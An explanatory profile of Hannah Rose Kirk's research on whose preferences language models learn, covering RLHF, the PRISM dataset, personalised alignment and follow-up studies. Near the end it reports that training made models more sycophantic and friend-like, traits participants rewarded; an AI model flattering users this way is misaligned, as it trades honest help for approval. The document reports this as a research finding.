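# Hannah Rose Kirk: the PRISM dataset, personalised alignment and research at the UK AI Security Institute

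## Kirk's career and the question of whose preferences models learn

Hannah Rose Kirk is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. She studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on very large collections of text to produce text themselves. She works on alignment, which means steering an AI system's behaviour towards a chosen set of preferences, values or goals.

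Kirk studies who chooses the preferences that AI models are steered towards, whereas much technical work on alignment takes those preferences as given and studies how to do the steering. Companies tune their chatbots on the judgements of people they pay to rate answers. In her early papers, she pointed out that these raters were few and that little about them had been documented. She went on to lead the PRISM dataset, which links the ratings of 1,500 people to information about who they are. Her later work concerns models that adapt to a single user and how prolonged chatbot use affects people.

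### From economics to AISI

Kirk graduated in economics from Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2018 and then spent two years in Beijing, where she took a master's degree at Peking University. Her thesis was about how culture and politics influence recommendation algorithms and content moderation on the Chinese internet, according to *Hannah Kirk*, a page from DemTech, an Oxford research group she once belonged to. She began a second master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2020 and a doctorate in social data science there in September 2021, according to the institute's *Hannah Rose Kirk*.

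Alongside her doctorate, Kirk worked in the online safety team of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In Oxford Sparks' *Hannah Rose Kirk*, she describes building systems to detect offensive memes and hate speech written with emoji. Such detectors learn from examples that people have labelled, so disagreement about what is hateful complicates their training, as differing preferences complicate the training of chatbots.

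Kirk probably moved to AISI, where she is a research scientist, between the spring of 2024 and February 2025. The 2024 PRISM paper lists only Oxford as her affiliation, while *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) lists both Oxford and AISI. In early 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute's profile still described her as a fourth-year doctoral student, but given her starting date that wording must date from 2024 or 2025, and it does not show whether she has since finished. The same profile mentions a best paper award for PRISM at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and project work with Google, OpenAI and Meta AI, companies whose methods she has criticised in print.

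She has also co-authored work outside this line of research. She was fourth author of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,298 people in the UK assessed written medical scenarios. Three chatbots, all since superseded, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

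AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release. It has no basis in legislation and, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, it cannot compel a company to disclose anything or block a model it considers unsafe. Its influence depends on the evidence it produces and on companies' cooperation.

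The AI Security Institute's research on human influence is the part of its programme closest to Kirk's work. In the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, this research consists mainly of laboratory studies with human users, covering open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. The agenda also announced plans to measure the effects of relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that show human-like traits and act to build a bond with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the four-week randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults that carried out those plans.

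### How a model learns from human feedback

Training on text teaches a language model to continue almost any passage, but it does little to teach the model which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Developers therefore collect human feedback, which can be ratings, rankings or comments on the model's answers. The best-known way to use this feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) describe the usual process in four steps.

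Developers start with a language model that has already trained on text, and often train it further on example answers that people have written. They then have it produce several answers to the same request and pay workers to judge which is better, usually out of two, though one team had workers compare as many as nine. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score predicting how highly people will rate it. In a common version, the gap between two scores represents the odds that a rater would pick one answer over the other, so equal scores mean an even split and a wide gap means near agreement.

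In the last step, the developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version.

In that last step, the reward model replaces the human raters, and in its standard form it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a type of question and 40 prefer a gentle one. A well-trained reward model will score the blunt answer somewhat higher, and the final step will then push the language model towards bluntness for every user, including those who resemble the 40. If the company had hired 100 raters with the opposite split, the same procedure would have produced a gentle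 chatbot. The procedure works as designed in both cases, but the outcome depends on who the raters are, which is why the make-up of the group matters so much to Kirk.

### The "tyranny of the crowdworker"

Kirk first argued at length in a preprint with Vidgen and colleagues, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), that researchers who spoke of "aligning" a model often left three things unspecified.

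Some researchers used "alignment" to mean that a model should follow instructions more reliably, and others to mean that it should absorb a set of supposedly shared human morals. It was also unclear what models should be aligned to, since a person's instructions, intentions, actual choices, considered choices and values can all differ. A student who asks a chatbot how to stay awake all night before an exam has given a clear instruction, but might on reflection prefer to hear that sleep would help more. Developers often obscured such differences by telling raters in detailed guidelines what a "good" answer was.

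The preprint by Kirk and colleagues also addressed whom the model was being aligned to, citing figures from developers' own papers. Five contractors supplied half of the data in a dataset that Nakano and colleagues built at OpenAI, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data in one from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", meaning the field's dependence on a small number of people paid to do small tasks through online platforms, most of them in the United States, to represent everyone who would use the finished model.

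Their second phrase, "implicit personalisation", describes the result. A personalised model adapts to a particular user's feedback. A model trained largely on the ratings of 20 people has, in a sense, already been personalised to those 20. The developers did not intend this, and the people who later use the model cannot tell whose tastes it reflects.

The word "tyranny" is a little unfair to the crowdworkers. They rate what the company shows them, under guidelines the company writes, and they can lose the work if they rate badly. Kirk and her co-authors recognise this, describing the workers in implicit personalisation as acting under the designers' narrow specifications. In at least 13 of the papers covered by their later review, the researchers themselves helped shape or judge the model, for example by writing example prompts, choosing topics or rating outputs. In one approach, people write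 a list of principles and an AI system then does the rating, which removes most of the crowdworkers, but it still matters who writes the list.

If most people wanted roughly the same things from a chatbot, 20 raters might do as well as 20,000. As evidence that the skew among raters has consequences, the preprint cites an experiment by Perez and colleagues, who found that models with more RLHF training expressed more polarised views on gun rights and immigration, leaned further towards liberal positions and endorsed some religions more than others. The experiment compared more training with less, not different groups of raters, so it shows that the training changed the models' views but not that the raters' own opinions caused the change. In the preprint, Kirk and her colleagues wrote only that the way developers applied RLHF "may" account for the shift. Their review, later the same year,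 treated the link to unrepresentative raters as shown, which goes further than this evidence supports.

### What the review of 95 papers found

The review, published at EMNLP 2023, a major conference on language processing, supported the diagnosis with broader evidence than two striking datasets. Kirk and colleagues searched two large archives for papers whose titles contained at least two terms from a list that included "alignment", "preferences" and "feedback", kept those that met their criteria, and followed up the references. This gave them 95 papers. Of these, 72 trained models on some notion of what people prefer or value, and 50 of the 72 used large language models.

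Only nine of those 50 papers documented their raters well, for example by giving a demographic breakdown. Most used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model. The raters whose backgrounds were known were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34 and with master's degrees. Only 21 of the 50 papers were clearly peer-reviewed.

The authors also identified five unsolved problems. People do not share a single set of preferences and values, and they agree on words such as "helpful" and "harmless" only when the words are left undefined. Researchers use "preference" and "value" inconsistently, sometimes for a taste in style and sometimes for a moral principle. Feedback can cover only a tiny part of what a model might be asked, so a model that has learned to rebut one kind of falsehood may not rebut another. Turning an idea like "good" into a rating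 scale is hard. Finally, crowdworkers do not represent the public.

The fourth problem includes the review's best evidence that the choice of raters matters. Several papers reported low agreement between raters, even where the developers had written long guidelines to produce it. If raters disagree, a different pool could produce a different reward model. The raters may differ from one another in lasting ways, in which case a wider pool would add views that the small one missed. But they may instead be individually inconsistent. The review cites research in psychology and economics on how people's choices shift with the order and layout of the options. In that case, adding raters would average out the noise and change little else.

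To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which person gave each rating and something about that person. Most of the papers did not include this information. Kirk and her co-authors recommended attaching an anonymous identifier to every piece of feedback and describing the raters' backgrounds as far as privacy allowed. Kirk did this on a large scale with PRISM the following year.

The review covers only papers in English, and its automated search stopped in February 2023, shortly before many new training methods appeared. Its counts describe the research that the first widely used chatbots drew on, not how companies hire raters now.

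### What laboratories disclose about their raters

Kirk could criticise the laboratories in such detail partly because they had published the relevant information. Four papers commended in the 2023 preprint for reporting full demographics came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, although OpenAI and DeepMind also produced papers with little or no such information. The laboratories have not improved on this since, and evidence from 2025 suggests that they disclose very little about the people behind their training data.

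*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no points about what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder by replacing more than half of the points and tightening others. Thirty-four of the points cover what goes into a model, from web crawling to energy use. Three of those concern data newly made by people: its source, the instructions given to the workers, and the workers' pay, protections and location. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

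IBM earned all 34, so disclosure on this scale is possible. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such companies considerably more open than those that sell to the general public, which make the chatbots most people use.

Even a company with a perfect score would answer only part of Kirk's question. The index covers where the workers are and what they earn, but not how old they are, what they believe, or how the work was divided among them. A company could therefore earn every point on human data without revealing whether five people had supplied half of it.

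## How PRISM was collected and what it shows

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues followed the recommendations of Kirk's review and also set out to compare what people say they want from a model with how they rate its answers. The paper won the NeurIPS award for best paper in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which is separate from the main track. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (2024), Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues praised PRISM for enabling research on disagreement in RLHF.

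### The survey and the conversations

The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 70 minutes on average. Collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Oxford researchers led the collection and analysis. Meta helped fund the project, and several AI companies gave access to their models.

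Participants began with a survey about their background and their use of chatbots. They described their values in their own words and wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave. They also used sliders to rate how important various qualities in a model were to them. These answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and these qualities averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed much more about whether a model needed to match their values, with scores spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

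Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations, two of each type. In unguided conversations, people could raise anything. Values-guided conversations had to be about something important to them, such as work, religion or family, and controversy-guided conversations had to be about something that people in their community or country disagreed about. Ordinary factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, would have produced little disagreement to study.

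The participant's opening message went to four models picked at random from 21, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers to each further message, both of which the participant rated. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. The ratings show contextual preferences, meaning what people prefer during an actual conversation.

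Most earlier datasets recorded only which of two answers a person preferred, so someone who would score them 90 and 10 looks the same as someone who would score them 52 and 48. Kirk and colleagues chose numerical ratings because a scale leaves room for personal judgement and shows how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. The drawback is that one person's 70 may be another's 50. They later wrote that it might have been wiser to collect rankings too.

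Prolific could match samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity only in the UK and the US, and only for samples of at least 300. The researchers therefore recruited 300 people from each, which let them study how preferences combine within one country's population and repeat the analysis in the other. They ran 33 national studies elsewhere, with quotas meant to give each region similar weight.

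The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. The topic, the models on offer or the design of the task may explain this, so the weak correlation does not prove that people misjudge what they want.

The written instructions also contain disagreements that the sliders could not pick up. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 by the values they mentioned. (Hale supervised Kirk's doctorate and co-wrote the PRISM paper.) Truthfulness came up in 49% of them and no other value in more than a quarter. But some people used it to mean answers with reputable sources, others to mean hearing every side, and a few to mean unpopular opinions that they thought models suppressed. Among the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Sepúlveda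 Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained errors, and in two cases the participant had preferred the answer with the most mistakes.

### What people talked about

To find out whether different people raise different subjects, Kirk and colleagues used a program to group opening messages by meaning. It placed 70% of them in 22 topics, from abortion to recipes, and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, they then ran a regression to estimate how much a person's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity or religion changes the chance of raising it when the other characteristics stay the same.

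Eleven percent of the resulting coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This suggests that identity affects what people ask, although most of the links tested were not significant. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

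People from different backgrounds also sent almost identical messages. Fourteen participants asked whether God exists, seven of them religious and seven not. In 40 cases, at least two people received exactly the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. Three people who wrote "Hello" and got the same greeting from Anthropic's Claude rated it 1, 24 and 100. Forty cases are not many, and a lot of them are greetings, but they show that different conversations are not the only reason people's ratings differ.

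### Ranking the models

Kirk and colleagues next asked whether different groups prefer different models. They used Pairwise Rank Centrality, which is related to Google's method for ranking web pages, to combine the ratings. The method first compares pairs of models that answered the same opening message. A model won if it was rated more than five points higher than the other; otherwise they tied. For each pair of models, this gives the share of comparisons that each one won.

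The next step is a random walk between models. A walker on model *i* picks another model, *j*, at random and moves there with a probability equal to *j*'s share of wins against *i*. Otherwise the walker stays put. With *n* models, the chance of moving from *i* to *j* in one step is *j*'s share of wins divided by *n* − 1. A model's score is the proportion of time the walker spends on it over many steps, which settles to a fixed value wherever the walk began.

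Suppose there are two models and A wins 75% of its contests against B. The walker is three times as likely to leave B for A as to leave A for B, so it spends three quarters of the time on A. With more models, beating a strong one counts for more than beating a weak one, because the walker is on the strong one more often. Unlike Elo ratings, which are best known from chess, the scores do not depend on the order of the contests.

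The researchers applied this to 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of conversations of each type. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, rose seven in Africa.

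Some of these moves may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, almost any of the top ten models could come first. Regional groups are small too, so their rankings would differ from the overall one even if people everywhere had the same tastes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which uses a language model to write principles that explain a set of choices, hints at what real differences might look like. Of two groups that the PRISM paper had described, one seemed to want concise answers and the other often wanted more detail, though those principles are based on 30 and 80 choices.

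The overall ranking also differed from that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models' answers. Among the 14 models in both, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did better. In MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, Rafael Mosquera, an engineer who worked on the project, called the low ratings for GPT-4 "very surprising". Chatbot Arena's users gave the models more programming problems and other practical tasks, whereas PRISM steered people towards discussing values and controversial topics, so each ranking may be accurate for different uses.

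Kirk and colleagues also tested whether style explained the scores. Scores were almost 3 points higher for each extra 100 characters, 7 points higher for answers with a list, and 9 points lower for refusals. But together, the features they tested accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.06). Most of the variation came from the content, the topic or the rater.

### Who chooses the model and who loses

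In the third analysis, the researchers examined who gains and who loses when a small group's ratings decide which model everyone uses. They did not have the resources to train a new model for every possible group of raters, so they drew panels from the census-matched samples, used each panel's ratings to identify its favourite among the 21 existing models, and calculated how well that model suited different parts of the population. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

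As a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, suppose 60% of people rate model A at 80 and model B at 65, while the other 40% rate A at 40 and B at 70.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 80 | 65 |
| Minority (40%) | 40 | 70 |
| Whole population | 64 | 67 |

A panel drawn only from the majority picks A, although B has the higher average. Each panel member gains 15 points from this choice, and each person in the minority loses 30.

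Comparing these averages assumes that a point on the slider means the same to everyone. Perhaps people in the minority use more of the slider, and their 30-point gap reflects the same strength of feeling as the majority's 15-point gap. If we shrink their ratings to 47.5 and 62.5, A leads on average by 67 to 64. A simple vote would also choose A, by 60% to 40%. To guard against this problem, Kirk and colleagues measured welfare both by average rating and by how often people chose a model when they saw it, and the results were similar.

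Larger panels mostly chose models that suited the population better than those chosen by smaller panels. In the US sample, all-male panels chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels chose models that suited the US population better on average than those chosen by mixed panels, but suited non-white participants worse.

No model was the favourite of a majority of people. In the US sample, people preferred the most popular model 45% of the time when its answer was among the four they saw, compared with the 25% expected by chance. That share would have been lower if they had compared it with all 20 rivals at once.

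The analysis cannot separate two reasons why panels choose differently. Men may like different answers from women, or they may ask about different things and so favour models that are good at those things. Either explanation gives companies a reason to hire a broad panel of raters, since a narrow one misses both the tastes and the questions of people outside it. Another limitation is that the samples are too small to be representative in respects that the researchers did not measure.

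### Group differences, individual differences and noise

Kirk's review had left open whether raters differ in lasting ways or are just inconsistent. PRISM allows a partial test, because in 44 cases a participant received the same answer from two or more models. Ratings by the same person differed by 5.8 points on average, and usually by about 1, compared with 35 points between different people. But the identical answers appeared together, so anyone who noticed could give them the same rating. The comparison therefore measures how precisely people place a slider, and they might still have rated the same answer differently the next day.

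Later studies found considerably more noise. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025 and had them talk to four models, then rate and rank them. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, showed pairs of answers from 100 unguided PRISM exchanges to new US raters, with about nine raters per exchange. The reliability of a single rater was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. About a quarter of the variation in scores therefore came from differences between answers that raters agreed on, and the rest came from taste, generosity with the scale and carelessness. Averaging nine raters' scores raised reliability to 0.74.

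But some of the disagreement that averaging removes may reflect lasting differences in taste. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants their own instructions from two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, however, and 47% edited the instructions, though mostly in small ways.

Group membership seems to explain less of the disagreement than either individual taste or noise. In an exploratory analysis, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found men about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly, helpful model, and people with graduate degrees about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Gaps of that size leave much disagreement inside each group. PRISM cannot separate the effects of group, taste and noise exactly, because most messages were each sent by only one person,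 and nobody else rated the answers. The evidence still favours recruiting many different people over filling demographic quotas with a few people each.

PRISM's sample limits how far its findings apply. Almost everything in the dataset is in English, and every participant was an online worker, so Kirk and her co-authors write that a "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker" remains. Israelis made up 94% of the Middle East group, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise the thin coverage of Africa, Asia and South America. Participants may also have kept a bad model in the conversation because it was more fun to talk to.

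PRISM used models from 2023, so the rankings are now of historical interest. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. But the answers averaged 89 words, and longer ones scored higher, so some models may have gained by exceeding the limit.

### Candidate answers and successor datasets

The most serious criticism of PRISM concerns the answers that people had to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Respondents chose between answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same questions to 21 models newer than PRISM's. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards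 secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. If a grieving religious person sees four secular messages of comfort, researchers can't learn anything about that person's faith from which one they choose.

To test whether this had affected PRISM, Zhang and colleagues took its opening messages and original answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning models on these picks moved them hardly at all towards that value. The researchers then told a single model to write four new answers representing diverse values, and used these in place of the originals. Models fine-tuned on the new answers beat the same models without fine-tuning about 70% to 90% of the time.

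The experiment shows that even a perfectly consistent traditionalist could have taught a model little about tradition by choosing among those answers. PRISM may therefore understate how much groups differ. Kirk and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem, warning that using models already tuned to certain norms would hide people's preferences for anything else. Because GPT-4o made the choices, the experiment does not show that the participants' own ratings are uninformative.

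Meta's dataset, Community Alignment, uses deliberately varied answers. It also collects more from each person and shows some messages to many people, which makes it easier to tell disagreement from noise.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Sets of answers compared | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
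| Messages put to ten or more people | None | 2,582 |

PRISM still covers far more countries, but it holds little data on each person, which limits its use for studying individuals. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalising models, puts the maximum at 50 rated examples per person, too few to build a dependable reward model for each.

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) respond to such shortages by studying groups, a level between one person and everyone. Their benchmark draws 12,149 test cases from 6,919 Reddit communities and treats votes on comments as signs of what a community prefers. The best of 17 models picked a community's preferred comment only 40% of the time, usually from about four options. Because Reddit votes come without survey profiles, they cannot show who within a community disagrees.

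PRISM-X, Kirk's own successor dataset, still focuses on individuals. It adds 8,473 conversations from people whose 2023 profiles and ratings Kirk and colleagues already had. This time they collected rankings as well as ratings, and asked participants what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

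## Fitting a model to each user: the case, the limits and the tests

### Why one reward model can fail

A standard reward model gives an answer one score for everybody, so it cannot represent two users who want opposite things. A personalised reward model lets the score depend on the user as well. The probability that user *u* prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is then

σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u))

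Here *x* is the request, *r* is the score, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Removing *u* gives the standard model.

Suppose one user prefers the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, another prefers it 20% of the time, and both give the same number of ratings. In the pooled data the shorter answer is chosen half the time, so a shared model learns to score short and long answers equally, just as it would if neither user cared about length. Separate models learn a score gap equal to the log-odds of each user's choices, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 for the first user and −1.39 for the second. They predict each user's choice correctly 80% of the time, while the shared model is right only half the time. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that standard training aims at the average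 of everyone's individual preferences.

The shared model may do better than this in practice. Kirk and colleagues point out in PRISM-X that if the first user mostly asks for facts and the second mostly asks for advice, the shared model can learn to state facts briefly and give advice at length without knowing who is asking. Separate models also need enough data. A user with no preference about length has about a 17% chance of picking the short answer in at least seven of ten choices, and a model trained only on those ten choices would wrongly learn that the user prefers short answers.

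### The argument for personalisation

In the 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues argued that developers were already accidentally fitting models to a few crowdworkers, and that the logical next step was to fit them deliberately to their users. They expected this soon, but wrote that no public chatbot like ChatGPT yet offered it. By the time the final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2024, OpenAI had begun to give ChatGPT a memory of past conversations.

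In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) define personalised alignment as adapting a model's outputs to an individual user. An ordinary language model predicts the next word from the words so far, and a personalised one also takes the user into account. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this from choosing among ready-made models, which they compare to buying a suit off the rack instead of having one tailored.

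A model can adapt its style, its knowledge of the user or the values it expresses. If someone asks for help planning a wedding, a model that adapts its style might give a short checklist because this person dislikes long answers. One that stores facts about the user would already have the budget, and one that adapts to values might default to a Hindu ceremony. Kirk and her co-authors chose weddings as an example because an OpenAI system, asked what a wedding looks like, had given mainly Western and American details. The preprint counted all of this as "utility". The final version makes respect for values a separate benefit, which is clearer because many people who would accept a shorter checklist might object to a model that adopts its user's politics.

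Kirk and her co-authors had reservations about their own proposal. In the announcement *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Kirk, Hale and Vidgen, 2024), Vidgen called personalised models "an obvious win", but "only up to a point". In the final paper, they also do not claim that people would, on reflection, endorse what a personalised model does for them.

### Benefits and the risks that come with them

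Most of the benefits in the 2024 paper have a matching risk, often with the same cause. A tutor that adapts to what a student has not yet understood is more useful, so the student may come to rely on it too much.

Users gain autonomy when they can tell a model how to behave. But a company may prefer to infer what users want from their behaviour, or from people who resemble them, which means profiling them without their consent. Kirk and her co-authors think that profiling is more likely when a model learns about users indirectly, and that explicit ratings are more likely to reinforce a user's existing biases.

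A model that seems to understand its user may be good company, but people may also form unhealthy attachments to it. The paper cites reports of users falling in love with chatbots on the companion services Replika and Character.AI. The preprint had made a stronger claim, that the risks of using such a model for mental health support outweighed the benefits.

Better representation can lead to polarisation. If a model can reflect a conservative Muslim's outlook as readily as a secular liberal's, its developers' outlook no longer dominates. But each user may then meet fewer opposing views, and if this happens to millions of people, society may become more divided.

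The authors did not rank these risks by likelihood or severity, and they took many of them from research on social media and recommender systems. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since tested some of the risks directly in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version knew nothing about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a survey. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it, though personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Over five days, at least, much of what the taxonomy attributes to personalisation seems to come from simply using a chatbot.

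### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and her co-authors proposed three tiers of rules, and a lower tier cannot override a higher one. States and international bodies set the first tier, companies the second and users the third. A user might, for example, ask for help with social media posts against immigration and want the model to always take their side and write in a short, sarcastic style.

| Tier | Who decides | What happens to the request |
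|---|---|---|
| Legal restrictions | States and international bodies | The model refuses to write anything that incites violence against immigrants |
| Provider's rules | The company offering the model | One company allows one-sided posts, while another requires the model to mention opposing arguments |
| User's choices | The user | The model keeps the posts short and sarcastic, and remembers to do so next time |

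The two versions differ on extreme politics. The preprint suggested that models might express different political views "only within the limits of liberal democratic values", which would exclude fascism. The final version leaves the hard decision about which views to allow to companies. One developer might let users align a model with far-right or far-left values, while another permits only more centrist positions.

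The first tier is straightforward where nearly every state agrees, as on child abuse material. Legislatures write the law and, in the preprint's version, the company that supplies the model must build in the restrictions. But some states ban criticism of their rulers, and under the proposal such a ban would belong to the first tier, so neither companies nor users could override it. A company operating in many countries could apply different limits in each, or apply the strictest everywhere and so extend one state's censorship to users in other countries. The 2024 paper mentions international human rights frameworks as a source of first-tier rules, but neither version says what should happen when a national law conflicts with them.

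The authors also left open how to decide which legal but harmful outputs belong in the first tier. They compared this problem to the UK's difficulties with its Online Safety Bill, whose early drafts treated illegal content and "legal but harmful" content separately.

The second tier brings back some of the central control that personalisation was meant to loosen. Users can freely choose things like length and reading level, which a company has little reason to refuse, but the company still decides on politics, religion and offensive humour, where people disagree most about values. The preprint acknowledges that the design gives more power to those at the top and calls this "both an opportunity and a threat".

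In the final version, Kirk and her co-authors partly answer the objection by expecting companies to set different limits, so that a user who dislikes one company's rules can try another. But they had distinguished choosing a ready-made model from personalisation. They also concede in the preprint that the first tier becomes hard to enforce too when users run an openly released model themselves.

Guan and colleagues propose a different outer limit, that models should adapt to users only within the universal values of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This limit does not depend on the laws of any one state. However, Kirk's review found that people agree on "helpful" and "harmless" only while the terms are undefined, so someone would still have to choose the definitions.

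Another objection is that personalisation can make a model less accurate for some people. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model answered 54% of objective questions correctly when given the persona of a Trump supporter and 62% when given that of an Obama supporter. Wrong answers are rarely illegal, so under the three tiers companies would be responsible for preventing this. *TriAlign* proposes penalising a model during training when its accuracy differs between groups. On a test of general knowledge, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 71% to 80%, and the answers also suited users' preferences better. However, the users were invented, and another language model judged what they would prefer.

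### Testing personalised models on PRISM

PRISM-X is the most direct test of Kirk's argument, because the people who judged the personalised models had also provided the ratings used to train them. Kirk and colleagues gave each of the 530 returning participants four models to compare, without telling them which was which. The first was an unmodified version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had trained the second on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants, and the third on the same data with a personal component. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

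Both trained models used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour the answers people chose over the ones they rejected, without a separate reward model. The personal component was ten learned vectors, or lists of numbers, which the model processed before the user's message. Each person's vectors were a weighted mix of a set shared by everyone, so that people who had given few ratings could benefit from what the model had learned about others.

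| Model | Share of first choices (25% by chance) | Rating out of 100, compared with unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| User described in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training alone achieved three quarters of the gain in ratings. The personal component added about 1.5 points, and participants said they would pay only 10 cents a week more for it. Evidently, either PRISM's users differ much less than the two in the example about short answers, or the pooled model had already learned to tell them apart by what they asked. Kirk and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to training on feedback from diverse people. But they did not compare this with training on feedback from a narrow group, so the experiment cannot show that diversity helped.

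Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer first answers. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the unmodified one, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. Training also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, which is a problem for the third tier because people may train a model towards behaviour that is bad for them.

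In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to test whether a reward model can predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. Their method infers a possible reason behind each of a person's past choices, matches it to the nearest entry in a shared set of learned types, and combines the result with the new request. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it correctly predicted 60.2% of choices between two answers, compared with 56.6% for a reward model that ignored the user. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 58.5% and 57.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

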